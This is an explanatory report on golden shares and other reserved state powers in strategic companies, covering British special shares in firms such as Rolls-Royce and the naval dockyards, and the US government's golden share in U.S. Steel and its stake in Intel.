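# Golden Shares and Government-Appointed Directors in Strategically Important Companies

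## How a golden share works and where it came from

A golden share is a share, usually a single one with little or no economic value, that lets its holder veto specified company decisions. The holder is usually a government, and the company is usually one that the government used to own and still worries about, such as an arms maker, an electricity generator or an airport operator. British ministers made golden shares popular in the 1980s, when they sold state industries to private investors but wanted a say over who could own them later. The term in British law is "special share".

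Besides holding golden shares, governments appoint directors, hold shares with extra votes, pass laws that let them block takeovers and, in China, work through Communist Party committees inside companies. A reserved power is any right of this sort that lets a state block, direct or learn of a company's decisions without running the company. Some people now propose reserved powers over the developers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The evidence on how such powers work in practice comes from the older cases.

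### Votes, resolutions and the articles

Someone who owns 10% of a company's ordinary shares normally has 10% of the votes at shareholders' meetings and receives 10% of any dividend. Shareholders elect a board of directors, which runs the business, mostly through executives it hires.

A company's constitution, called the articles of association in Britain and the certificate of incorporation, or charter, in the United States, sets the terms of a golden share. According to *Articles of association*, a British government guide from the Insolvency Service, the articles usually cover the appointment, removal and powers of directors, the rules for meetings, voting rights, dividends and the transfer of shares.

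Shareholders in British companies make decisions by ordinary or special resolution. An ordinary resolution needs a simple majority (over 50%), according to the explanatory notes to the *Companies Act 2006*. A special resolution needs at least 75%, and when a meeting counts votes by shareholding, the Act bases the percentage only on members who actually vote. Section 21 of the Act, *Amendment of articles*, states that "A company may amend its articles by special resolution," so three quarters of the votes cast at one meeting are enough to rewrite the company's constitution.

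Class rights are an exception. A company may issue several classes of shares, each with its own rights. According to the notes to the *Companies Act 2006*, these typically concern votes, dividends and the return of capital when a company winds up. Under section 630 of the Act, a company can vary class rights only as its articles provide or, if they have no such provision, with the consent of the class. The class consents through written agreement from holders of three quarters of its shares or a special resolution at a separate meeting. The obvious use of this rule is to stop a majority from voting away a minority's dividends. The rule is older than the 2006 Act, and the lawyers who drafted Britain's special shares used it for a different purpose.

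### A worked example

A company might have 1,000,000 ordinary shares, each with one vote, and one non-voting special share owned by the government. The government fears a foreign buyer, so the company's articles include a protective clause, say Article 50, that forbids anyone to hold more than 15% of the shares. Hansard (1986), the official record of Parliament, shows that Cable and Wireless, a British telecoms company, had such a clause.

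Article 50 is weak on its own because a bidder can offer the shareholders a good price on condition that they delete it first. If every share votes, 750,000 votes are enough to delete it. Full turnout is rare, and if only 600,000 shares vote, 450,000 votes are enough, which is 45% of the company. Giving the government's share a vote would not help, since it would be one vote in 1,000,001. Section 630 protects class rights, but it does not yet protect Article 50, because the article is a rule for all shareholders and not a right of the special share.

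To prevent ordinary shareholders from voting to delete Article 50, drafters add an Article 51. It treats any amendment or removal of Article 50 as a variation of the special share's class rights, which takes effect only with the written consent of the share's holder. The minister holds the only share in that class, so even if all 1,000,000 ordinary votes favoured deletion, Article 50 would stand until the minister consented in writing.

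The bidder would next try to delete Article 51 first and then Article 50. Rolls-Royce's *Articles of Association* prevent this by listing the article that sets out the government's special share first among the protected articles. Section 630 of the statute also treats a change to the clause on varying class rights as itself a variation of those rights. Shareholders might also try to dissolve the company and start again without the restrictive clause, so the Rolls-Royce list includes voluntary winding up.

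The holder of a golden share can veto certain changes by refusing consent, but has few other rights. At Rolls-Royce, the minister may attend and speak at general meetings but not vote, has no claim on profits, and may return the share for its face value at any time. In 1986, Cable and Wireless wanted to exempt foreign stock exchanges' nominee organisations, which hold shares on other people's behalf, from its 15% cap. The directors put the amendment to the annual meeting as usual, but they also needed the government's consent.

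A company can also protect a clause under section 22 of the *Companies Act 2006*, which lets its articles require more than a special resolution to change certain provisions. A 95% threshold would make Article 50 much harder to delete. Unlike the special share, however, it would leave the decision with the ordinary shareholders, who may all want the bidder's money.

It still has limits. The 2006 Act preserves the courts' powers over schemes of arrangement (court-approved reorganisations of a company) and over unfair treatment of members. A gap in the list will more often be the problem. In the example, the board could sell the factories to the foreign bidder, who would then not need the shares, so drafters have to list asset sales separately. Cable & Wireless' list, given in its *Privatisation History*, covers changes to certain articles, voluntary winding up, a material disposal of assets,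 and the issue of shares with different voting rights.

### Blocking, acting and information

The share in the example gives the government only a veto. Reserved powers come in three kinds, and a government may have one without the others.

A blocking power only lets the holder stop changes that somebody else proposes. A minister with a 15% cap on shareholdings can keep a foreign buyer out, but he cannot make the company keep a shipyard open or accept a contract. He can bargain, though, by consenting to one thing in return for a promise about another. When an MP asked in 2000 how often ministers had used their golden shares to intervene, the Treasury minister Stephen Timms replied in Hansard (2000) that the powers varied but that none let ministers "intervene" in the day-to-day running of a company. He knew of three uses in the previous year, all of them consents to restructurings that the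 companies had requested.

An acting power lets its holder make something happen, for example by appointing a director or issuing an instruction. British governments relied on such powers before golden shares existed. A 1973 table in Hansard's *Companies Government Participation* lists the state's shareholdings in private companies and the number of directors the government had nominated to each.

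An information power entitles the government to notice of meetings, access to papers and regular reports. It matters because a veto is of little use if the government hears about a decision too late. The government will always learn of changes to the articles in time, because they need a shareholders' vote. But boards can agree asset sales in private, so the government can veto a sale only if somebody tells the minister in time.

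### What a golden share is not

A golden share leaves ownership, board appointments, profits and losses with private investors, whereas full nationalisation transfers them all to the state. According to Hansard (1996), the British shares had a face value of £1 each, and ministers could not put a market value on them because nobody could trade them.

Cable and Wireless shows how a golden share differs from an ordinary minority stake, because the state held both. It sold its last ordinary shares, 22.7% of the total, in December 1985 and kept the special share until February 2002. In the example company, a 22.7% stake would carry 227,000 votes, enough to defeat any special resolution when turnout is below 908,000. That veto is broader than a golden share's because it covers every special resolution, not just the listed ones. But the stake ties up public money, shrinks in percentage terms when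 the company issues new shares, and does not stop the holders of the other 77.3% from selling to a foreign buyer. The 15% cap, which the special share protects, does prevent such a sale.

Founders of technology companies often keep control through dual-class shares, which give them extra votes on every shareholder decision. A founder who holds 100,000 of a company's million shares, with ten votes on each, has 1,000,000 votes against 900,000 and can choose the board alone. A golden share does not let its holder elect directors unless the company's articles add that right.

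Regulation by statute or licence binds every company in an industry, whoever owns it, whereas a golden share binds one company through that company's own constitution. Officials at HM Treasury (1988) saw that the two could overlap when they briefed the chancellor, Nigel Lawson, on the sale of the electricity industry. They argued that the operating licence would already ensure competent management of each local distributor, so it was "not obvious" that the distributor's owner mattered. They also asked why the smaller privatised generator should have permanent protection from takeover when new competitors would have none.

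### The British privatisations

The Thatcher government wanted to sell state companies to private owners but limit who those owners could be. An early case was Amersham International, a maker of radioactive materials that the government sold in February 1982. Asked what would keep the company in majority British control, a minister answered that a special share let the government prevent "unacceptable changes in control" (Hansard, 1984). Cable and Wireless had no special share when the government first sold about 49% of its shares in 1981. The company issued one in November 1983, nine days before the notice of the second sale. The timing suggests that ministers saw a need for the veto only when they were about to lose voting control.

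By July 1985 the government had special shares in eight companies, which Hansard (1985) lists with the minister responsible for each. By December 1989 the number had grown to 22, including ten water companies (Hansard, 1989).

These shares served two purposes. Nicholas Ridley, then trade secretary, told the Commons that some special shares were "timeless" and protected national security, while others had a time limit and sheltered a company until it could compete after years of state ownership (Hansard, 1989). Among the companies his department was responsible for, British Telecom, Cable and Wireless, British Aerospace and Rolls-Royce had timeless shares, and British Steel and Jaguar had temporary ones. Ridley disliked both kinds because, he said, a special share could force a minister to make a choice that looked partial, as he had just had to do over Jaguar.

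Treasury papers show that in November 1988 ministers disagreed about which electricity and water companies belonged in which group. Cecil Parkinson, the energy secretary, called every electricity company in England and Wales strategic and wanted permanent shares in all of them. Ridley, then responsible for water, thought the water companies could justify a two-year share at most. Peter Walker, the Welsh secretary, wanted a permanent one for Welsh Water because he expected the Welsh public to resent a takeover by foreigners or by another water company. Lawson proposed permanent shares for the larger generator, the grid and the two Scottish companies, and five-year shares for the rest. Guise, writing from Downing Street, urged Margaret Thatcher in a minute titled *Special Shares in Electricity Generators* to let the generators' shares lapse after five years too, since permanent protection from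 takeover "is bound to sustain inefficiencies".

The result was a compromise in which some golden shares had an expiry date and others did not. Hansard's (1995) table for January of that year has 30 entries, 16 of them with no expiry date. The shares in the twelve regional electricity companies were due to expire on 31 March 1995, while those in both generators, National Power and PowerGen, had no date.

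The minister could end a share that had no expiry date by redeeming it. Amersham's articles allowed redemption from 31 March 1988, and that July Parkinson announced that he had decided to redeem the share because the company no longer needed protection (Hansard 1988). By July 2000, shares in 32 companies had expired or been returned to the company, and 26 remained, according to a government list that ministers believed was complete but would not guarantee (Hansard 2000). The list for May 2003 has 25 (Hansard 2003).

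| Sector | Expired or redeemed, 1980 to July 2000 | Held in July 2000 | Held in May 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence | None | BAE Systems, Rolls-Royce, VSEL, Rosyth and Devonport dockyards | BAE Systems, Rolls-Royce, BAES (Marine), both dockyards, QinetiQ, AWE |
| Nuclear | AEA Technology | British Energy and two subsidiaries, UK Nirex | British Energy, UK Nirex |
| Electricity and gas | 12 regional electricity companies, National Grid Company | National Grid Group, National Power, PowerGen, Scottish Power, Scottish & Southern Energy, Viridian, BG, Phoenix Natural Gas | National Grid Transco, Scottish Power, Scottish & Southern Energy, Viridian, Phoenix Natural Gas |
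| Oil | Britoil, Enterprise Oil | None | None |
| Water | 10 water and sewerage companies | None | None |
| Telecoms and post | BT | Cable & Wireless | Consignia (the Post Office) |
| Transport | Mersey Docks | BAA, Belfast International Airport, Stena Line, three rail companies | The same six, and National Air Traffic Services |
| Other | British Steel, Jaguar, Amersham, British Technology Group | CDC, Partnerships UK | CDC, Partnerships UK, Troika |

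No defence company appears in the column of expired shares. Water has disappeared entirely, and electricity shrinks from one list to the next.

Other governments copied the idea. France, Italy, Spain and Portugal used versions of it in their own privatisations, and Boris Yeltsin introduced it in Russia by decree in November 1992. Brazil kept a golden share in the aircraft maker Embraer, and Israel kept one in the shipping line Zim.

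The number of British companies with golden shares then fell. In May 2003 the European Court of Justice ruled against the special share in the airport operator BAA, and by July each department was checking its own shares against the court's judgments, according to Hansard (2003). A Treasury answer in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the HM Treasury* puts the total at 11 companies in March 2014. The National Audit Office's *List of Companies in Government by Department* (2015) still included BAE Systems.

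## British special shares in defence companies

Special shares have lasted longest in defence. The easiest one to follow in detail is the government's share in Rolls-Royce, which makes jet engines and the reactors that power the Royal Navy's submarines. The articles of association that the company's shareholders approved in May 2022 run to more than 70 pages, about a dozen of which deal with the government's rights.

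### The share and the articles it protects

Only a minister or somebody acting for the Crown can hold Rolls-Royce's special share, so a bidder cannot buy it. The business secretary usually holds it, not the defence secretary. Shareholders need the holder's written consent to change any of eleven articles of association, or parts of them, or to make any other change that alters a protected article's effect. A hostile majority therefore cannot pass a new article that cancels the limit on foreign ownership while leaving its wording unchanged.

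Article 121, one of the eleven, forbids directors to appoint alternates to attend and vote in their place. Without it, British directors could send foreign alternates to board meetings, and the rules on directors' nationality would have little effect.

The minister has less control over changes to the definitions at the front of the articles. The definition of "Group", for example, determines which subsidiaries' sales need consent. The company must tell him of any proposed change to the definitions, and he can veto it by replying within 20 business days that it would damage his rights, a judgment he must make reasonably and in good faith. If he misses the deadline, the company can go ahead.

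The board and the minister can also relax the protected articles without a shareholders' vote. The board makes regulations, which override the relevant article once the minister approves them. The regulations cannot set the limit on a foreign holder below 15%, so they can only loosen the rules on foreign ownership.

### Which sales need consent

The board needs the minister's written consent before it sells all or a "material" part of the group's assets, or of its nuclear business. It must also use its control over subsidiaries to stop them from making such a sale. Transfers within the group are exempt. The nuclear business means designing, making, selling and supporting reactors and reactor cores that could propel a submarine, so it excludes power-station reactors that could not.

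A sale is material if it reaches 25% on any of three measures. The company compares both the net assets it is selling and the sale price with the net assets of the group or of the nuclear business. It also compares average pre-tax profits over three years.

The separate test for the nuclear business provides most of the protection. Suppose, with invented figures, that the group has net assets of £4 billion and the nuclear business £400 million. Under a group-wide test alone, Rolls-Royce could sell the entire nuclear business for its book value without the minister's consent, because it would be only 10% of the group's net assets. Under the nuclear test, the minister has a veto once the assets or the price reach £100 million.

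The drafters anticipated some ways of avoiding this requirement. Connected sales count as a single sale. If Rolls-Royce gives up control of a nuclear subsidiary, its whole interest in the subsidiary counts, not just the part it sells. Selling 51% of a subsidiary worth 30% of the nuclear business would therefore need consent, even though the stake sold is only about 15% of the business. The minister can also ask the auditors to settle a valuation, and their decision is final.

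Rolls-Royce could also avoid the veto in other ways. It would need consent to sell 30% of the shares in a subsidiary that held the whole nuclear business, but not if the subsidiary issued new shares that gave an investor 30%, because a share issue counts as a disposal only when Rolls-Royce loses control. It could also dispose of 56% of the business without a veto through three unconnected sales, each of 24% of what then remained, provided that new accounts came out between them. The definition of a disposal does not mention licences, so it is unclear whether the company would need consent to license its reactor designs to another firm.

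### The limit on foreign shareholders

Article 54 states the principle that the company "should be and remain under United Kingdom control" and bars any foreign person from having an interest in 15% or more of the votes. Foreign persons include foreign governments, people without British nationality, and companies registered or run abroad. A British company also counts as foreign if foreigners hold more than 30% of its votes and make up at least a third of its directors. Directors who habitually follow foreigners' instructions count towards that third, which makes it harder to avoid the limit by appointing British directors.

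The directors of Rolls-Royce apply the rule. When a shareholder reports an interest of 3% or more, the directors can ask whether the shareholder is foreign and demand evidence. They may also decide "in [their] absolute discretion" that it is foreign, whatever it has declared.

If the directors find that a Canadian pension fund holds 17% of the shares, for example, they must send it a notice giving it 21 days, or longer if they think that reasonable, to get below 15%. The fund has to sell slightly more than two percentage points, and it cannot sell to another foreign holder whom the purchase would bring to the limit. Until it complies, it cannot use the shares named in the notice to vote or attend meetings, and it can transfer them only to comply. The votes pass to the chairman of the meeting, who may cast them as he likes.

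If the fund does nothing, the directors sell the shares for it. They choose the time and price on the advice of bankers or brokers and send the fund the proceeds, less costs and without interest. The fund also loses its votes. It has little chance to object because the directors need not give reasons and the articles make their decision final, although the courts keep their statutory powers over unfair treatment of shareholders.

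Many investors hold shares through a clearing house or its nominee, so their own names do not appear in the register. Under Article 84, the nominee can vote a share only if, at least 48 hours before the poll, it passes on a declaration of whether the person directing the vote is foreign. The company then disregards foreign votes above the limit.

The minister has no role in enforcing the rule on foreign-held shares. Directors elected by the shareholders investigate, send the notice and sell the shares. They may assume that a share is British-held unless something identifies it as foreign-held, and they are not liable for a mistake made reasonably and in good faith. The special share only stops the shareholders from deleting the rule, so the government depends on the board to enforce it.

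Article 54 does not restrict British buyers either, so the special share would not stop a British company outside foreign control from buying every ordinary share in Rolls-Royce. To prevent the purchase, ministers would have to rely on competition law or on the National Security and Investment Act, which lets them block takeovers by buyers of any nationality.

### Directors and their passports

The government does not choose any of Rolls-Royce's directors. The articles instead limit whom the shareholders and the board can choose.

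The chairman and the chief executive must each be a British, American or EU citizen, and at least one of them must be British. If the chief executive is not British, the most senior manager of the nuclear business must be British, and the board must set up a security committee of its British directors with the necessary clearance to handle British matters that require it.

No more than half of the directors may be non-British, and the same limit applies to any committee to which the board delegates its powers. Each director must tell the company about a change of citizenship. A chairman or chief executive who no longer qualifies loses that post at once but may stay on as a director. If a director's change of citizenship puts the board over the limit, that director loses their seat unless the board chooses another non-British director to leave instead. If the board is still over the limit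 after that, it has three months to comply.

Under these rules, a director can lose office without any action by a minister, but only because of nationality. A minister who thinks a British chief executive is incompetent or is neglecting the submarine programme cannot use the special share to dismiss him.

### How the government loosened the terms

The rules used to be stricter. Rolls-Royce's *Foreign Shareholding Limit* (2002), a stock exchange announcement of 26 March, reported that the government would consent to three changes. The company would drop its 49.5% limit on total foreign shareholding, require a simple majority of British directors instead of 75%, and be free to appoint a non-British chairman if the post was non-executive. The 15% limit on any one foreign shareholder, or on a group acting together, would stay. Shareholders still had to approve the changes at the annual meeting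 on 30 May.

Foreign investors already held 44.6% of the shares, less than five points below the limit, and the company promised to warn the market if the figure passed 46%. Under a limit on total foreign ownership, unlike a limit on each investor, a foreign fund with only 0.1% of the company could be in breach because other foreigners had bought first. As the total approaches the limit, foreign buyers have reason to stay away, which tends to lower the share price and make it harder for the company to raise money.

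While total foreign shareholdings were limited to 49.5%, British holders were certain to have a majority of the votes. Now that the limit has been removed, four unconnected foreign investors with 14.9% each could together hold 59.6%. "United Kingdom control" therefore means that no single foreign investor controls the company, which is much weaker than control by British shareholders.

The terms continued to soften after 2002. On a board of twelve, the 75% rule required nine British directors, a simple majority requires seven, and the 2022 articles require only half, which is six. The 2022 articles also allow an American or EU citizen to be chief executive. Each step needed a minister's consent, so the special share slowed changes to the 1980s rules and gave the government a say in them.

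### BAE Systems, the dockyards and the current list

The government holds a similar special share in BAE Systems, Britain's largest arms maker, with a 15% limit on any one foreign holder and a requirement for a British majority on the board. It also holds a special share in the part of the group that builds submarines. Rolls-Royce has no second special share, and the disposals clause in the parent company's articles protects its reactor business instead.

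Note 6 of the Ministry of Defence's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026) lists seven companies in which the department held a special share on 31 March 2026, each share valued at £1. The list omits the parent companies of BAE Systems and Rolls-Royce because the business department holds the special shares in them. Its predecessor, the Department of Trade and Industry, held those shares in July 2003, when Hansard published an earlier list. The table compares the Ministry of Defence's holdings on the two dates.

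| Company | Business | July 2003 | 31 March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devonport Royal Dockyard | Submarine and warship refits | Special share | Special share |
| Rosyth Royal Dockyard | Naval dockyard | Special share | Special share |
| BAE Systems Marine | Submarine building | Special share in BAES (Marine) | Special share in BAE Systems Marine (Holdings) |
| QinetiQ | Defence research and testing | Special share in QinetiQ Holdings | Special shares in QinetiQ Group, QinetiQ Holdings and QinetiQ Limited |
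| Exolum Pipeline System | Fuel pipelines | Not on the list | Special share |
| AWE | Nuclear warheads | Special share | Wholly owned by the ministry |

The three QinetiQ shares are in companies at different levels of the group. A share in the parent alone might not stop it from selling the subsidiary that does the work, unless the parent's articles also restrict disposals, as Rolls-Royce's do. The same difficulty came up at Rosyth in 1989, when the opposition MP Gordon Brown asked whether the defence secretary could use a golden share in a takeover of the dockyard. A minister replied that the special share was in Rosyth Royal Dockyard plc, not in the separate management company, 35% of which belonged to the electronics group Thorn EMI (Hansard, 1989). The government instead controlled changes in the management company's ownership by requiring the defence secretary's prior written approval.

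The dockyard shares can give the government more power than the one in Rolls-Royce. Devonport Royal Dockyard's *Annual report and financial statements* (2026) describe one special share and 5,350,001 ordinary shares in the company, which belongs to the engineering group Babcock. In "certain extreme circumstances", set out in Article 6 of its articles of association, the defence secretary can use the special share to overrule the votes of all the ordinary shares. Otherwise, the two classes rank equally.

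This power lets the minister act, whereas the special share in Rolls-Royce gives him a veto. Shareholders in a British company can appoint and remove directors by ordinary resolution. If Article 6 lets the minister outvote Babcock on such a resolution, he could replace the dockyard's board in an emergency and direct the dockyard's work through the new board. How far he could go depends on which circumstances count as extreme and which resolutions the article covers. The dockyard's assets would still belong to the company, because the power is only over votes. Rolls-Royce's articles also give the minister no right to take over assets, even if the company breaks the rules on disposals.

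The government has a stronger power at Devonport because the yard refits and maintains nuclear submarines, and the navy could not quickly move that work elsewhere. In 1996 the Labour MP Rachel Squire asked about the nationality of consortiums that wanted to manage the project to refit Trident submarines there. The minister James Arbuthnot answered in Hansard that the dockyard company itself would control the project, and that the government would keep its special share to protect "essential national security interests" in the facilities.

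Contractors ran AWE in 2003, but the Ministry of Defence took full ownership of the company in 2021, so it does not need the veto that a special share would give it. The ministry also owns all of Sheffield Forgemasters, which makes heavy steel components, and Octric Semiconductors, a chip maker it bought in September 2024. In March 2026 it valued Sheffield Forgemasters at £591.6 million and Octric at £59.4 million, compared with £7 in total for its seven special shares.

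### What the shares do not reach

Rolls-Royce needs the minister's consent only to change the protected articles, wind up the company or make a large disposal. Article 122 leaves all other decisions to the board. The board can raise the price of an engine, cancel a research programme or make thousands of people redundant, and the minister's only right under the articles is to speak at the next general meeting. Shareholders can also raise the company's £12 billion borrowing limit without his consent, because the article that sets it is not one of the eleven protected articles.

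The special share protects the nuclear business better against a sale than against neglect. If the board stopped investing in submarine reactors and let experienced engineers leave, it would not have disposed of anything, so the 25% test would not apply. The government would keep its veto, but the business would be worth less each year.

The government influences such matters mostly as a customer. Devonport Royal Dockyard, which works primarily for the Ministry of Defence, had revenue of £1.87 billion in the year to March 2026. A 15-year agreement on their terms of business expired in March 2025, and the two sides were negotiating a replacement to run until March 2032, which the ministry would award under the regulations for contracts without competing bidders. Prices and workloads at the yard depend on those negotiations, in which the ministry and the dockyard need each other about equally.

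## The US government's golden share in U.S. Steel and stake in Intel

The British government attached special shares to state-owned companies that it was about to sell. The United States got its first golden share in June 2025 from a private company, U.S. Steel, as a condition of letting a Japanese rival buy it. Two months later the U.S. government became the largest shareholder in the chipmaker Intel, with 433 million ordinary shares and very little say over the company.

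### How a blocked takeover led to a golden share

Nippon Steel agreed in December 2023 to buy U.S. Steel for $14.1 billion, or $55 a share, about 40% above the market price. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments that reviews foreign takeovers for security risks, examined the deal under section 721 of the Defense Production Act. The committee feared that Nippon Steel might cut American steelmaking capacity to suit its operations elsewhere, according to the law firm Cravath's client note *Following De Novo CFIUS Review, U.S. Government Approves Nippon Steel's Proposed Acquisition* (2025).

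The committee's members could not agree on conditions that would remove the risk, so they left the decision to Joe Biden, who prohibited the purchase on 3 January 2025. The companies sued. Donald Trump had opposed the sale as a candidate, but in April he ordered a new review. No president had reopened a closed CFIUS review before, as Cooley, Carone and Liu (2025) note in *Presidential Action Regarding Nippon Steel Establishes Two New Significant CFIUS Precedents*.

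Trump allowed the deal on 13 June. His order, *Regarding the Proposed Acquisition of United States Steel Corporation by Nippon Steel*, keeps Biden's prohibition in place unless the companies sign a national-security agreement with the government and "remain in compliance thereafter". A breach after the merger could therefore revive the ban, and Nippon Steel might have to sell U.S. Steel. The companies signed the same day and completed the purchase on 18 June.

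Such contracts, known as mitigation agreements, are common. About 20% of the deals notified to CFIUS in 2023 won approval with conditions. Friedman, McAllister and colleagues (2025) summarise the terms of this agreement in *Nippon Steel and U. S. Steel Announce Finalized Merger Agreement*. Nippon Steel must invest about $11 billion by 2028, most directors and all key managers must be US citizens, and Nippon Steel may not interfere when U.S. Steel seeks protection under American trade law. The unusual term was the golden share. The government has kept the agreement confidential, but U.S. Steel filed its charter, which sets out the share's rights, with the securities regulator.

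### What the share gives its holder

U.S. Steel issued a single share of Class G preferred stock. It pays no dividend, the government cannot transfer it, and it carries no voting power beyond the rights listed in the charter.

A subsidiary of Nippon Steel owns all the ordinary shares, so it could otherwise rewrite the charter. Amending the charter is therefore a reserved matter, as it is under Rolls-Royce's articles. The clause, which Techdirt's *Corporate Deal Making Made Easy* reproduces, also covers changes made indirectly through a merger. Any reserved action the company takes without consent is "null and void ab initio", meaning that in law it never happened. The government normally enforces a mitigation agreement after the event, with fines or a claim for breach of contract. Voiding a decision is a stronger remedy when the decision exists mainly on paper, like a change of name. It is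 less useful against a plant closure, because the workers may have found other jobs by the time a court rules.

The table lists the main reserved matters in the June 2025 charter, according to Friedman and colleagues, S&P Global (2025) and Newsio's *Trump now wields sweeping veto power over U.S. Steel* (2025).

| Decision that needs consent | End date |
|---|---|
| Amending the charter | None reported |
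| Changing the company's name, moving its headquarters from Pittsburgh or its legal home abroad | None reported |
| Cutting, waiving or delaying $10.8 billion of promised investment | None reported |
| Closing, idling or selling Granite City Works in Illinois | 18 June 2027 |
| Closing, idling or selling any other US plant | 18 June 2035 |
| Cutting employees' base salaries | 2030 |
| Moving production or jobs abroad | None reported |
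| Making material purchases of competing American businesses | None reported |
| Making material changes to the sourcing of steel and raw materials in the US | None reported |

There are exceptions, including for temporary idling. The companies must also keep their average spot price, the price of steel sold outside long-term contracts, at or above 85% of a six-month market average.

This list reaches much further into the business than the British one. The minister who holds the Rolls-Royce share can veto the sale of a quarter of the reactor business but cannot stop redundancies, while the holder of the U.S. Steel share can veto a pay cut or the idling of a single mill. Some of these vetoes work almost like orders. Nippon Steel has promised to spend $10.8 billion, so the right to veto any reduction is in effect a right to make it spend the money. But the holder cannot demand anything beyond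 the promises, such as a new mill or more investment.

The holder may also appoint and remove one director. U.S. Steel had a board of seven in July 2025, four of them US citizens, according to AIST's *U. S. Steel Announces its Board of Directors* (2025). Trump's *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation* (2025), dated 20 November, fills the government's seat by appointing David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer, as the Class G director. It also designates William Kimmitt, the under secretary of commerce for international trade, to exercise the consent rights. Both men keep these roles while they work for the government, unless Trump decides otherwise.

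### Trump's name in the charter

While Trump is president, the reserved matters need "the written consent of Donald J. Trump or President Trump's Designee". At any other time they need the consent of the Treasury and Commerce departments, so another president would have no right of consent under the charter and would have to act through the two departments. This contradicts what the White House told reporters who asked about the wording, that the share was "not granted to Trump specifically, but to whoever the president is", according to Associated Press' *US Steel takeover gives Trump special powers that future presidents won't have*. Newsio reports that a White House official also said future presidents could take over the veto themselves, but that would require amending the June wording.

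The difference may not matter much in practice. Stephen Heifetz, a lawyer who used to serve on CFIUS, pointed out that both departments work for the president. But two departments have to put their consent in writing, and their officials can object or delay, while Trump can decide alone. David McCall, the president of the United Steelworkers union, said Trump had "assumed a startling degree of personal power over a corporation". Trump said the share "gives you total control", which overstates the power of a list of vetoes and one board seat.

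The charter bars people connected with Ancora, an investment firm that had campaigned to replace U.S. Steel's management, from serving as Trump's designee.

U.S. Steel's charter may have changed since June. The Deep Dive's *US Steel Charter Gives Trump Personal Veto Power, Not Government 'Golden Share'* identifies the June document as the Fifth Amended and Restated Certificate of Incorporation, but Trump's November letter cites the Sixth. U.S. Steel would normally have needed consent from Trump or his designee to adopt the new version.

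### Granite City

Granite City Works had not made its own steel for two years when Nippon Steel took over U.S. Steel. U.S. Steel had idled one of the plant's blast furnaces in 2019 and the last in 2023. The plant kept processing slabs into sheet for construction, containers, pipes and cars.

In early September 2025, less than three months after the takeover, U.S. Steel told the plant's roughly 800 workers that operations would stop in November. The company planned to concentrate on its mills in Pennsylvania and Indiana. It promised not to lay off any of the workers or cut their pay, so they would have been paid while the plant was idle.

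The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, learned of the plan and telephoned the chief executive, David Burritt. *Trump is already wielding his 'golden share' authority at U.S. Steel* (Paoli, 2025), citing the Wall Street Journal's unnamed sources, reports that Lutnick said he would not allow operations to stop and that Trump would use the golden share. On 19 September the company reversed its decision without saying what had changed, and said that it would supply slabs to Granite City "indefinitely".

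Three days later the White House said it had blocked the plan "with the threat of the president invoking his golden share authority", as reported in the Associated Press article *Trump Blocks US Steel Plan to Stop Processing at Plant* (2025). A comment in the Harvard Law Review, *White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation*, describes this as an exercise of the veto, but by the White House's account the threat was enough. As a result, nobody had to settle whether the plan broke the agreement. The union accused U.S. Steel of trying to "wiggle out" of its commitments, and the company insisted that it was complying in full. The company could have argued that a plant with 800 people on the payroll was only temporarily idle, though no restart date in the notice to workers has been reported.

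It is harder to say whether national security had much to do with it. The government's case starts with the committee's original fear that Nippon Steel would reduce American capacity. Granite City's rolling lines are part of that capacity, and the companies agreed not to idle this particular plant before a set date. Cravath lists duties to consult the government before closing plants among the ordinary terms of mitigation agreements in such cases. Trump went further in his letter, writing that national security depends on the continued operation of U.S. Steel and "its various United States production facilities". If that is right, closing any of them is a security matter. The Harvard Law Review comment adds that section 721 lets the president decide which factors count and bars courts from reviewing his finding of a threat.

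However, the Granite City plant lost its last working furnace while U.S. Steel was still American-owned, so a foreign owner's priorities cannot explain the decline. U.S. Steel planned to move the work to other American mills, and the committee had not warned against that. The plant's protection also ends in June 2027, eight years earlier than at the other plants, which fits a bargain over jobs better than a concern for national defence. The charter probably gave the government the right to object, but the security reason for doing so was weak.

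### Intel: a large stake with few rights

The CHIPS Act of 2022 subsidises semiconductor factories in the United States, and Intel was its largest beneficiary. The Commerce Department awarded Intel about $8 billion and the Defense Department up to $3 billion more, but by August 2025 the company had received only $2.2 billion. That month it agreed to issue the government 433.3 million shares, a stake of about 9.9%, at $20.47 each, for a total of $8.9 billion. Trump boasted of having "paid ZERO" for the shares, which the government bought with grants it had already awarded.

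The government's stake in Intel gives it no board seat. According to the Los Angeles Times' *How a thuggish White House and feckless board led Intel to give*, the government has also promised to vote at annual meetings for every proposal that Intel's board endorses and against every one the board opposes.

The government is Intel's largest shareholder, and its promise to vote with the board makes the directors more secure. Suppose that holders of 70% of the shares, including the government with its 9.9%, vote on a proposal that the board opposes. The proposal needs more than 35% of all shares to pass. Since the government votes against it, that support has to come from the other 60.1%, so supporters need about 58% of the independent votes instead of half.

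The government also gave up a power over where Intel builds factories, its right to take back grant money, in exchange for shares that it must vote as the board wishes. Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* explains that the CHIPS Act let the Commerce Department reclaim money from a company that failed to build what it had promised. Intel was behind schedule on a plant in Ohio. Under the share deal, the department paid Intel faster and agreed to treat the company's grant obligations as discharged as far as the law allowed, except for some duties to the Defense Department.

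The government's Intel stake has been a good but volatile investment. It was worth $61.7 billion at its peak on 30 June 2026 and $27.1 billion about five months later.

### The legal basis

No statute explicitly authorizes the government to demand a golden share or take equity in a chipmaker. The administration has not published a detailed legal justification, so Lawfare reconstructs the likely one from three broadly worded laws.

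For U.S. Steel, section 721 lets CFIUS "negotiate, enter into or impose, and enforce any agreement or condition" that reduces a security risk. CFIUS has used this power in the past to make contracts, but the wording does not rule out a share. According to the Harvard Law Review comment, the golden share is lawful for this reason, and because its terms do not appear to infringe the company's constitutional rights. The main precedent, *Ralls Corp. v. CFIUS* (2014), requires the government to show an affected company the unclassified evidence and let it reply, and according to the comment, nothing suggests the government failed to do so. Cravath does not dispute the legality, but calls a direct right to appoint a director, together with vetoes on matters with little connection to steel capacity, a significant departure from practice. Friedman and colleagues also see a conflict with Trump's investment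 policy, which tells CFIUS to stop using complex, open-ended agreements.

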